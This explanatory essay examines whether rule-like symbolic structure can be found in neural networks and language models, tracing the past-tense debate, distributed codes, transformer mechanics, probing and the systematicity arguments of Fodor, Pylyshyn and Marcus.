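# Whether rule-like structure can be recovered from distributed representations in language models

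## Rules, symbols and distributed representations

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, trained to predict the next word of a text. It has no words, parse trees or equations inside it. Yet such models write grammatical English, do arithmetic and produce working code, which linguists, logicians and programmers have long described using discrete symbols and rules for combining them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the same sentence both as a syntax tree made of words and as a string of decimals that begins 0.15164, 0.30177, -0.016763. The tree structure is not apparent from the decimals.

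In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers were already debating whether the numbers inside a neural network contain rule-like structure, such as a tree. Networks were tiny then, and the debate was mostly about human minds. Today the question is also a practical one about machines, because researchers can read and change any number inside a network.

### Symbols and rules

The standard example is the English past tense. Most verbs take *-ed*, and about 180 are irregular. A device that produces past tenses could store a list of every verb with its past tense (walk, walked; jog, jogged; go, went), or it could store a rule and a much shorter list of exceptions. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince write the rule as Past(x) = x + "ed" and an exception as Past(go) = went. Where both apply, the specific entry blocks the general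 rule, which is why adults don't say "goed".

A rule is an operation stated over variables, which are placeholders, so it applies to any item of the right type. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the example of a system that sets the variable *verb stem* to an instance such as *fax*, then joins that instance to *-ed* to form *faxed*. The operation is the same whichever stem fills the variable.

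A symbol is a discrete item that keeps its identity wherever it occurs and combines with other items through operations that depend on form. According to Marcus, higher-level operations treat everything that a system encodes with the same symbol in the same way. A word's identity includes more than its sound. *Ring* and *wring* sound alike, but their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*, so a system that encoded only the sounds of words could not tell which past tense to use.

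A list of past tenses and a rule for forming them give the same answers for every verb on the list, and differ only on verbs that aren't on it. In 1958, Jean Berko found that children given invented verbs produce forms like "jicked", which was evidence against the idea that they learn past tenses purely by rote. This doesn't quite establish that they use a rule, because a learner could also produce "jicked" from the similarity in sound between *jick* and verbs like *kick* and *lick*, without using a variable.

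Pinker and Prince think the better reason for positing rules is that they split a complicated pattern into simple steps that feed one another. The past-tense ending sounds like a *t* in *walked* and a *d* in *jogged*, and it has its own vowel in *sweated*. On the rule-based account, one rule attaches the suffix without regard to sound, and another adjusts the sound without regard to tense. Between these steps is an intermediate stage, the stem plus the unadjusted suffix. A network that worked this way would have to pass through some corresponding state, which researchers could search for.

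### Fitting a rule, encoding it, computing by it

"The model has learned the rule" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest meaning is that the model's behaviour *fits* the rule, so its outputs are the ones the rule would give. The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by it in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined boys in two Danish schools who learn English from different sets of rules that allow exactly the same sentences. Both sets fit what all the boys say, but each set guides only the half who learned from it. Marcus gives a numerical example of how the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. If a system given 2, 4, 6 and 8 returns each number unchanged, most people would expect it to return 7 when given 7. The function "repeat even numbers, subtract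 one from odd ones" fits the same four answers but returns 6.

A stronger claim is that the network's internal states *encode* something about the rule, such as whether a verb is regular or whether a subject is plural. An observer could read this information off the states, but the network might not use it. For example, the stored list of past tenses could have an extra column that marks each verb as regular or irregular, even if the look-up procedure never uses that column.

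The strongest claim is that the network *computes by* the rule. This means that some internal state serves as the variable, some operation treats every value of that variable the same way, and together they produce the output. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies Quine's question to language models. If many sets of rules describe a system's behaviour equally well, and the system explicitly represents none of them, what makes one set the right one? To answer this, the paper draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which is based on the causal structure behind the behaviour. On that account, the list and the rule differ in what causes the network to produce *walked* and *jogged*.

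A system can compute by a rule without containing a written copy of it. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, gives the example of a thermostat. "If the room is colder than the setting, turn the furnace on; otherwise turn it off" describes the device accurately because its parts are arranged so that temperature and setting have those effects, but no part stores or reads the sentence. Touretzky adds that a single artificial unit could learn to do the same job by drawing a straight line between "on" and "off", so success at such an easy task does little to show whether a system processes symbols.

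### Local and distributed codes

How a network represents an item affects how anyone might find it. In a *local* code each item has a unit of its own. In a *distributed* code each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. With four units, each either on (1) or off (0), four verbs might look like this:

| Verb | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
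| jog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| go | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| sing | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

The third unit stands only for *go* in the local code, but in the distributed code it is on for both *jog* and *go*, so it can't identify either verb by itself. Four on-off units can form sixteen patterns in the distributed code, while the local code can represent only four verbs with them. The distributed code also builds in similarities between verbs. *Walk* and *jog* share a unit, so any change that training makes to the connections from that unit affects both verbs.

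The drawback of the distributed code is ambiguity. Activating *walk* and *go* together turns on all four units, and so does activating *jog* and *sing* together. The local code gives the two pairs different patterns. Larger networks have a version of the same problem when they store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

A code can also be distributed for one kind of item and local for another. In the right-hand column, no unit stands for a single verb, but the second unit stands for regularity, since it is on for the two regular verbs and off for the irregular ones. The past-tense network that started the argument in 1986 was distributed for words, meaning that none of its units stood for a particular word.

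Real networks use decimals where the table has ones and zeros, which makes their states harder to read but not necessarily less orderly. McCoy and colleagues show why with pairs of letters. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, so that the pair CA becomes [3, 1], which is easy to decode. Now replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference, so that CA becomes [4, 2] and AC becomes [4, -2]. Neither new number stands for a single letter, but half the sum of the new numbers gives the first letter and half their difference gives the second. When hundreds of dimensions are mixed this way, the result looks like noise to a person, but another part of the network can undo the mixing with ordinary weighted sums. The fact that the decimals don't look like a tree is therefore very weak evidence that they contain no structure.

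### Inside a transformer

Virtually all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Their basic component, the unit, is much older. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains that each unit's activation depends on the sum of the activations of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. Training adjusts these weights.

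Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics". This complicates the search for rules over verb stems, because the tokenizer may split a stem into fragments that linguists would not recognise as units.

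The model gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and also supplies information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Later layers take this total as input, so information that an early layer computes about a word can remain available to them.

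Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Take "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be *are* and not *is*. The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, and the last noun is singular, so something has to bring the plural over from "keys". An attention head gives the current token and each earlier one a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the current vector a weighted mixture of what it reads at those positions. In symbols, with *h* for the vector at position *i*, *a* for the weights and *v* for what the head reads at position *j*:

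h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j

GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in each of its 96 layers, 9,216 in total, and during training they can specialize in different kinds of dependency. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to memory addressing in a conventional computer, because information at one position can direct the model to another.

The *feedforward* layers, usually called MLPs (for multi-layer perceptron), work on one position at a time. An MLP computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, puts each sum through a non-linear function, and combines the results into a new vector that it adds to the stream: h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i). Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, illustrates the non-linear step with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. For inputs near zero, its output varies smoothly, but for large positive or negative inputs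 it flattens out close to one or zero and behaves much like a switch. Training can therefore make a continuous network behave almost discretely.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This description of the forward computation omits only some rescaling of the vectors.

This description of a transformer doesn't mention nouns, stems or rules. That alone shows very little, as Pinker and Prince said of the networks of their day, because one can't point to rules in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems either. Touretzky noted that the comparison is imperfect. Engineers build a computer's circuits to carry out instructions, so a description in terms of instructions must exist. A learning procedure only reduces error, and it may or may not produce anything that a description in symbols would capture exactly.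 The design of a transformer therefore cannot settle whether it has rule-like structure, and researchers have to examine what a particular trained network does.

### Probes and interventions

Behavioural tests show whether a model's behaviour fits a rule. To find out what the model's states encode, researchers train a *probe*, a second and usually much simpler model, to predict some property from the first model's activations. They might record the activations for thousands of sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations probably contain information about grammatical number, but the probe may have picked up on something else, and the model may not use what the probe finds. According to Boleda, the earlier probing work could show that language models encode syntax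 but not how they encode it.

A *causal intervention* goes further by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Millière describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues combined probing with intervention on an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained a probe to read whether the subject was singular or plural. Then, where the network had got subject-verb agreement wrong, they adjusted its activations slightly so that the probe's reading moved towards the correct number. The network's agreement improved, so it must have been using something close to what the probe had found.

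Boleda reports work from 2019 in which Anthony Bau and colleagues altered a single unit in a translation network as it processed the word "supported", and the French verb switched from the past *a appuyé* to the present *appuie*. This is good evidence that the unit helps control tense. It is not yet evidence of a rule, because the unit could just as well select between two entries in a stored list. Showing that it is a variable in a rule would take more than one successful edit.

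### Three readings

Pinker and Prince distinguished three ways in which networks might relate to theories built from symbols and rules, and their names for them are still used. These distinctions help define what it would mean for a search for rule-like structure to succeed or fail.

- On the *eliminative* reading, no principled mapping exists between the network's workings and the steps of a symbolic theory, and rules are only a rough summary of what the network does.
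- On the *implementational* reading, the network carries out a symbol system, much as hardware runs a program, and the rules describe its operations exactly at their own level.
- On the *revisionist* reading, a symbolic level of description survives, but the operations that networks find natural may force theorists to posit quite different symbols and rules from the ones they began with.

In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues still laid out much the same options and guessed that the truth lies somewhere between the first two.

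Philosophers also use "eliminative" for the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. That view can be related to the one Pinker and Prince describe, which removes symbols and rules from the explanation of how a system works. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues that there is at least an apparent tension between network models and our ordinary picture of ourselves as thinkers. But someone could be an eliminativist about the past tense, in Pinker and Prince's sense, without having an opinion on whether people have beliefs.

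## The eliminative reading

The eliminative reading began in 1986 with *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, in which the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a small network that learned to turn verb stems into past tenses. They argued that explaining how it does so doesn't require the notion of a rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A short rule describes the pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

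Rumelhart and McClelland's honeycomb analogy does not by itself establish the eliminative reading, since Touretzky's thermostat also has no written rule inside it, yet a rule accurately describes how it works. But they went further, holding that a rule is only a description of the language and that an exact account of what speakers do has to refer to units and connections.

If they are right, there should be cases where the rule gets the behaviour slightly wrong and the network gets it right. They had one from their earlier work on reading. People see letters more accurately in strings that follow English spelling patterns, such as SLET, than in random strings. A network with units for letters and words, and none for spelling patterns, showed the same effect. It also showed just as much benefit for SLNT, which has no vowel and breaks the patterns, and so did human readers. This is the most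 persuasive sort of evidence for the eliminative reading, because here the spelling rule makes a wrong prediction. (Someone could always propose a different rule that lets SLNT in, though Rumelhart and McClelland knew of no set of spelling rules that matched the network exactly.)

### The past-tense network

The network took the sound of a verb stem as input and produced the sound of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland needed to represent words of any length with a fixed number of units, so they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for a word boundary and A for the vowel, *came* becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. They called these triples Wickelphones, after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. By their count, English has about 35 distinct sounds, which gives 42,875 possible triples. A network with an input unit and an output unit for each triple would need about two billion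 connections.

To shrink the network, they described each sound by four features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the speaker makes it at the front or back of the mouth. A *Wickelfeature* combines one feature from each of three neighbouring sounds. For example, "interrupted consonant, then vowel, then interrupted consonant" fits both *came* and *bid*. They kept 460 of these combinations. Each triple of sounds turned on 16 units, plus most of the units for similar combinations. This blurring was deliberate and helped the network to generalise.

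Every one of the 460 input units had a connection to every one of the 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, and there was nothing in between. Each output unit *i* added up the weights *w* from the active inputs *a*, and the total determined how likely it was to turn on:

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

P(unit i turns on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

Here θ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random its response is. All the connections started at zero. If an output unit stayed off when it should have been on, training added 1 to the weights from the active inputs and lowered the threshold by 1. If it came on when it should have been off, training did the reverse.

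A toy version shows how one set of weights can hold both a regular pattern and an exception. It has eight input units and eight output units. Every input turns on one unit from {1, 2, 3}, one from {4, 5, 6} and one from {7, 8}. The output repeats the first two and swaps the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. A network this size can store at most eight unrelated pairs, but it learned all eighteen pairs that follow the pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained a fresh network on one regular pair and one exception, 1-4-7, which the network had to leave unchanged. It learned both fairly well. When they introduced the rest of the eighteen patterns, it started to swap the 7 in the exception as well, and after 40 rounds it still made this mistake more than half the time. By 500 rounds, strong connections from units 1 and 4 to unit 7 had corrected the error.

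The toy network's weights are quite easy to read. Each of the first six input units has a weight of about 60 to the output unit with the same number and about −37 to the other two in its group. The weights therefore encode the regularity without using a variable. "Repeat the first item" consists of three connections, 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and 3 to 3, and training adjusted each one separately. A fourth unit added to the group would have no such connection, so the network would not copy it. Marcus later turned this limitation into a general argument.

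The full simulation followed the same course with real verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped when the new verbs were added. From about round 11 to round 30, regularised forms (the stem plus *-ed*, or the irregular past plus *-ed*) were stronger in the output than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children go through similar stages, first saying *came*, then sometimes *comed* or *camed*, then *came* again.

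Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. It got over 90 per cent of the Wickelfeatures right. When they let it produce whole words, the correct form was among the strong responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. For six of the other 12, including *jump* and *pump*, no response was strong enough to count. The network never chose the wrong ending among the three regular ones, though it sometimes added two, as in "dripted". For the irregular verbs it produced "catched" and "digged", but it gave *wept* alongside "weeped" and *clung* alongside "clinged".

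Rumelhart and McClelland's network produced the past tense in one step, where the rule-based account has two. It used the same step for *walk* and *go*, and for both familiar and new verbs. They thought it equally misleading to call the network one big rule or a store of memorised pairs. Whatever looks like a rule results from similar verbs reinforcing one another in the shared weights.

### The objections and what became of them

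Pinker and Prince praised the model for its precision and examined it in great detail. They concluded that it failed at its task because of its architecture.

One objection is that the network cannot represent certain words, because its input records which triples a word contains but not how many times or in what order. In ordinary spelling, for example, *banana* and the invented word "bananana" both contain just the triples #ba, ban, ana, nan and na#, so they would have identical codes. Rumelhart and McClelland had said that they knew of no two words with the same sequence of triples. That may be good enough for 500 English verbs but not for a theory of language, since some languages form words by repeating parts of other words.

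The network can also learn rules found in no human language. Since every input unit connects to every output unit and all the weights start at zero, nothing in the design favours keeping the stem intact. Reversing a word, by exchanging the first and last members of every triple, should be no harder to learn than copying it.

This helps to explain the strangest outputs. For *mail* the network produced "membled", for *tour* "toureder" and for *squat* "squawked". A rule that adds an ending to a stem can be applied to the wrong verb, but it can't turn *mail* into "membled", because it leaves the stem unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland had already noted that most of these responses were only just strong enough to count, and that extra connections among the output units might remove them. They also noted that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only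 51 per cent of the time. That is a fair point, but children don't usually make mistakes like "membled".

Another objection concerns the training schedule. The network began to over-regularise in the same round that Rumelhart and McClelland added a large number of regular verbs to its training. They admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but defended it by pointing to the sudden growth in young children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince rejected this defence because, in transcripts of children's speech, they found no matching jump in the share of regular verbs when over-regularisation begins. If they are right, the network reproduced children's learning curve because of a change in input that children do not experience.

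Their broadest objection was that a pattern associator, a network that links features of inputs to features of outputs, is better suited to irregular verbs than to regular ones. They repeated it in AIList Digest's *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), an online exchange with the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Irregular verbs fall into families that sound alike, such as *sing* and *ring*, whereas the regular ending goes on any stem, whatever its sound. People say that a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie, not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun *stick*. A network that receives only the sound of the word has no information about where the verb comes from.

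In the same exchange, Pinker and Prince limited their claim to pattern associators that use distributed codes for sounds, and did not say that no network could learn the past tense. They also reported that Egedi and Sproat had tested their diagnosis by building a network with an extra layer, a better learning procedure and a code that recorded the position of each sound. It succeeded and failed in nearly the same places as the original. Harnad was unimpressed and asked how many attempts had been made. He thought a network could easily learn from examples that the regular ending is the default.

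In the 1990s a symbolic learning program outperformed the existing networks on unseen verbs by a wide margin, and then a better network outperformed the program. McClelland and Patterson shifted attention to the rule itself. As they describe it, a symbolic rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply regardless of the verb's sound and meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. They report that the observations fit the network on every count. McClelland had co-written the original model, and his opponents disagreed with him about the evidence. Reviewing 25 years of the debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say who had won, although they thought the model's main ideas had spread through much of the study of language.

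In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the debate with an encoder-decoder network, which reads the stem one sound at a time and then writes the past tense the same way, so it doesn't need the unordered triples. They argued that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's objections and handled invented verbs much as people do. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. How well it matched people's responses to invented verbs varied from run to run, and even the combined runs matched them less well than an older rule-based model did. Modern networks can therefore learn the past tense, but how closely they resemble people remains in dispute. Neither finding settles whether the newer network contains anything like a rule, because both concern its outputs rather than how it produces them.

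### Models of a corpus

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) gives one of the clearest recent arguments that language models are eliminative, although Veres is a defender of grammar. The paper contrasts language models with classical symbol systems, in which "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are different symbols that behave alike only if there is an axiom that both are days of the week. In a network, the two words have similar vectors, and similar vectors have similar effects, so no axiom is necessary.

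Veres makes a related point about logic. A classical system infers P from "P and Q" using the form of the expression, so the inference works for any P and Q, however long or unfamiliar. He says that a network makes this inference only because training associated the two expressions, and that it would fail with formulas it had not seen. He adds that the vector for a word depends on its sentence, so "I" has a different vector in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". In his view, this contradicts the idea that a whole gets its meaning from parts that stay the same.

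The argument from context is weaker than it looks, because a vector that varies with its context may still contain a part that stays the same. In McCoy and colleagues' sum-and-difference code, for example, changing either letter changes both numbers, but simple arithmetic recovers both letters. The claim about unfamiliar formulas is a prediction that researchers can test on trained networks.

Veres acknowledges that probes have found something like syntax trees in the vectors of language models. In response, he draws on the philosopher Ryan Nefdt, who distinguishes structure in a system's states from structure in the process that produces them. This is similar to the difference between encoding a rule and computing by it. Veres's response is the strongest form of the eliminative reading for current models. On this view, everything the probes find is really there, but it doesn't explain the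 models' output.

Veres's main argument uses computer code to conclude that the success of language models is no evidence against grammar in human language. Programming languages have phrase-structure grammars because their designers wrote them, in a notation that John Backus based partly on Noam Chomsky's work. Language models with no built-in grammar nevertheless write valid code. In a 2021 test, only about 3 per cent of one model's answers to introductory problems failed because of syntax errors, even though the best model tested passed fewer than 15 per cent of the test cases. If a network's success with English showed that English has no grammar, its success with Python would show that Python has no grammar, which is absurd. Veres would rather call language models "corpus models", since they capture the statistics of a particular collection of text.

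Veres (2022), in *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, turns this into a dilemma. If a network learns the grammar of Python, then it is implementational, and the interesting thing about it is how it learned the rules. If it doesn't, it imitates the output of a rule-governed system without having the rules. He prefers the second option and thinks the networks treat English the same way.

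The argument from code shows that a network's success doesn't imply that the language has no grammar, since Python's grammar settles which programs are valid whatever happens inside a network that writes them. But the argument gives no reason to prefer the second half of the dilemma, because one would expect a low rate of syntax errors both from a network that had learned the grammar and from a very good imitator. Veres says that the models, "by hypothesis", have not learned it, but that assumes the point in question.

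### Symbols in the problem, networks in the algorithm

Griffiths and colleagues agree with part of the eliminative reading, but they use symbols for more than summarising behaviour. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The *computational* level states what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level gives the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the *implementation* level describes the physical parts. In Marr's example of bird flight, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, bones and muscles explain how a particular bird takes off.

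Griffiths and colleagues place grammar, logic and programming languages at the computational level and subsymbolic processes, which operate on numbers that don't individually stand for words or concepts, at the algorithmic level. Psychologists used to infer that people have symbols in their heads from the way they combine familiar elements, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do much of this too. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data, and language models' novel sentences are mostly grammatical. If a system with no built-in symbols can do this, the behaviour is no longer good evidence that the algorithm uses symbols.

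They keep symbols in the explanation because the networks that behave this way have all learned from text, code or mathematics, which symbolic systems generated. To explain why a model writes *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", one has to mention that English verbs agree with their subjects, because training rewarded that pattern. This gives the rule a larger role in the explanation than Rumelhart and McClelland allowed. But it explains only why the network ended up with its weights, and leaves open whether anything in the network works like the rule.

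Griffiths and colleagues place the truth somewhere between the eliminative and implementational readings. They point out that some attention heads copy text largely regardless of its content, which resembles an operation over a variable. But they also note that a small change to the syntax can break the larger mechanisms containing these heads. They ask for new evidence about the algorithm, from better behavioural tests or from inside the networks.

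### Whether success without built-in symbols is evidence

Eliminativists emphasise that nobody put rules into either the 1986 network or a modern language model. This shows that designers don't have to install rules to get rule-like behaviour, but training may still have produced them.

The distinction hardly matters for the past-tense network, because a rule had nowhere to develop. The input connected directly to the output, so no state could correspond to the stem with its suffix attached but not yet adjusted. The eliminative reading of that network is probably correct, as one can mostly see from its wiring. A transformer with dozens of layers has plenty of room for intermediate states, so the result can't simply be carried over to it.

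Whether a network needs symbols depends on the task as well as the architecture. Touretzky argued that the networks of the 1980s had succeeded because their problems were easy enough to solve by matching patterns, and that harder problems might force a learning procedure to build a symbolic level. One of his examples was languages that form words by doubling the whole stem, as in "dum-dum", which requires an operation that works on any stem. Another was understanding a story in which John walks into a restaurant where Mary works. A listener infers that Mary will bring the menu and John will read it, which requires fitting two new people into the roles of waitress and customer. The past-tense network's success showed that inflecting English verbs doesn't require symbols, but it provided little evidence about tasks like these.

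There is also direct evidence that training can change how a network generalises without any change to its design. Griffiths and colleagues report that standard networks often fail to combine familiar parts in new ways, even after training on perfectly systematic data. *Meta-learning* gives a network many small learning problems in turn, so that it practises generalising from a few examples to new cases. After this training, quite small networks became much better at inferring rules and combining them. They also reproduced some of the ways people depart from strict rules, and did so better than a purely symbolic model. These results concern behaviour, so they don't establish that the networks acquired symbols. But they make it unsafe to infer that a trained network lacks a structure because its designers didn't build it in.

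An eliminativist therefore needs more than a successful network. Touretzky demanded phenomena that networks can explain and symbolic models cannot, and in 1987 he thought nobody was close to finding them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) set a similar standard in *Connectionism and the Mind*, though they are more sympathetic to networks. They say a network model should account for what rules already explain well, and also for learning and variation without added mechanisms. If it only reproduced what the rules do, they say, it would probably not be worth building. The readers who saw the letters of SLNT as easily as those of SLET are a small example of the evidence both standards require. The equivalent for language models would be errors that follow from a network's vectors and weights but not from any reasonable set of rules.

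## The implementational reading

The best-known argument for the implementational reading starts from behaviour that would be surprising in a system without symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They called this property *systematicity*. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, because he could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

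Older arguments for symbols relied on the claim that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland denied this, citing how hard people find sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity doesn't require any such claim, which also makes it easier to check in a network of fixed size.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about minds. Applied to a network, their argument goes roughly like this:

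1. The network is systematic. If it can process "John loves the girl", it can process "the girl loves John", and this is no accident.
2. The explanation is that its representations of the two sentences share *constituents*. A constituent is a part with a meaning of its own, and it is present whenever the whole is, as the word *John* is present in both sentences.
3. The network's operations are sensitive to structure, like the inference from "P and Q" to P in a classical symbol system.
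4. A network either lacks such constituents and operations or has them. If it lacks them, nothing about it explains why it is systematic. If it has them, it is carrying out a symbol system.

It follows that any network that is systematic for a reason implements a symbol system.

### Does systematic behaviour require symbols?

Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model is systematic. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that transformers do rather well on some tests of systematicity but often struggle to combine familiar parts in new ways. So the premise that they are systematic is at best approximately true. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for exceptions such as idioms, since knowing what *kicked* and *bucket* mean doesn't help anyone understand "kicked the bucket". But they thought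 that real gaps in an ability would count against a symbolic theory and might refute it.

Even where a model is systematic, symbols may not be the reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network whose designer adds a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". They replied that stipulating systematicity isn't enough, because something has to make networks systematic, and a symbol system was the only mechanism known to do so. For language models, training data may be another. In a large English corpus, most names that occur as subjects also occur as objects, so a model could learn to handle each position separately. If that were the whole explanation, the model should fail when a name that appeared only as a subject in training is used as an object.

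Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. An entirely symbolic grammar could have separate categories for subjects and objects, and list *John* only under subjects. It would allow "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases as structurally different. Having symbols doesn't explain this, so the explanation has to include which categories the system uses.

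### Constituents and operations

One argument for shared constituents is that an alternative, representing each sentence as a set of features, fails. A network of this kind might represent "John loves Mary" with the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it would add Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same six features. More specific features, such as being the person who loves Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that the network would then need about as many features as English has sentences.

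This is a good argument that a network needs some way of binding items to their positions, but a weaker argument that the items must be separate parts of the representation. McCoy and colleagues' sum-and-difference code has no separate part for either letter, yet a network can recover both. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a symbol system could spread the contents of its memory over many locations, but they require the physical counterparts of the symbols to cause the system's behaviour. Smolensky, who proposed combining items with tensor products, had a long dispute with Fodor's side over whether a mixed code can meet this requirement.

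They also require a constituent to mean much the same thing wherever it occurs. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for slightly different relations in the two premises, the conclusion would not follow. This is true even if both relations were transitive, since "furrier than" is transitive too, and nothing about speed follows from "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris". The vectors in a transformer vary with context, so on this view a search for constituents has to find a part of the vectors that stays constant and show that the model's inferences depend on it.

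To illustrate structure-sensitive operations, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The second is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" activates a unit labelled "A". The network would run the same way without the labels. Its designer could include the inference from "P and Q and R" to P but leave out the one from "P and Q" to P, whereas the tape machine uses one operation for both.

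An implementational network needn't contain its rules in readable form. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, only the data that the rules operate on must be explicit. A program that analyses sentences needs explicit representations of their structure, but its grammar can be implicit in its wiring. This suggests looking for symbols in a language model's activations, though the rules may exist only in what the weights do to those symbols.

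### Is the choice all or nothing?

The last premise has the most obvious weakness, because a network could have constituents and operations that work for most words but fail for some. Such a network has too much structure to be called unstructured, but calling it a symbol system would leave out the failures. The dilemma works well against the simple networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, in which every unit is atomic, but it is much less persuasive for a large trained network that is only partly systematic.

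Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, raise a different objection to the dilemma. Several network modellers had already tried to build structured representations, although Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that such modellers avoid them. Chater and Oaksford conclude that the two camps' disagreement can't be about structure. They accept that networks are theories of implementation, but dispute what follows from that.

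### Marcus and the identity function

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what a network must contain to be systematic. In 1998 Marcus asked whether the usual training methods could produce it. He argued that networks without operations over variables can't learn to extend a universal rule to arbitrary new items, and he later developed this argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

His argument depends on the idea of a *training space*, which contains every input whose individual feature values all occurred in training, even if their combination did not. Suppose a network trains on 101 and 011. The input 111 is in its training space, because each digit was 1 in at least one example. The input 110 is outside it, because the last digit was never 0.

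Marcus tested the simplest rule over a variable, f(x) = x, which returns whatever it receives. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. He asked people to consider examples such as these:

- 00010 → 00010
- 01100 → 01100
- 11110 → 11110

All the examples were even numbers. When he then asked what 11111 should produce, people consistently answered 11111, though he describes the testing as informal.

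He gave ten-digit versions of the problem to a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. After training on all 1,024 possible inputs, it copied them correctly. When he trained it only on even numbers, it copied every digit of an odd number except the last, so ten 1s produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

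The reason lies in *back-propagation*, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights. For a connection from unit *i* to output unit *j*, the change in weight is:

Δw_ij = η · a_i · (t_j − o_j) · o_j · (1 − o_j)

Here η is the learning rate, a_i is the activation of the sending unit, t_j is the correct output and o_j is the actual output. Changes to the connections from the input units are also multiplied by the sending unit's activation. For even numbers the last input unit is always 0, so the weights from that unit keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also always 0, so every example trains that unit to stay off. The other nine output units learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the tenth, because the formula for one output unit has no term for any other.

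More experience with the last digit doesn't help either if it comes from a different task. Marcus trained a network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, and then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. The network failed to reverse the odd ones. People who see WXH become HXW and HKX become XKH have no trouble turning SOC into COS.

The network gives the same answer as Marcus's other function, "repeat even numbers, subtract one from odd ones". That function also fits the training examples, so, as Marcus says, the answer isn't wrong. He claims that people generalise differently, and that a system with a variable and a copy operation would generalise as people do.

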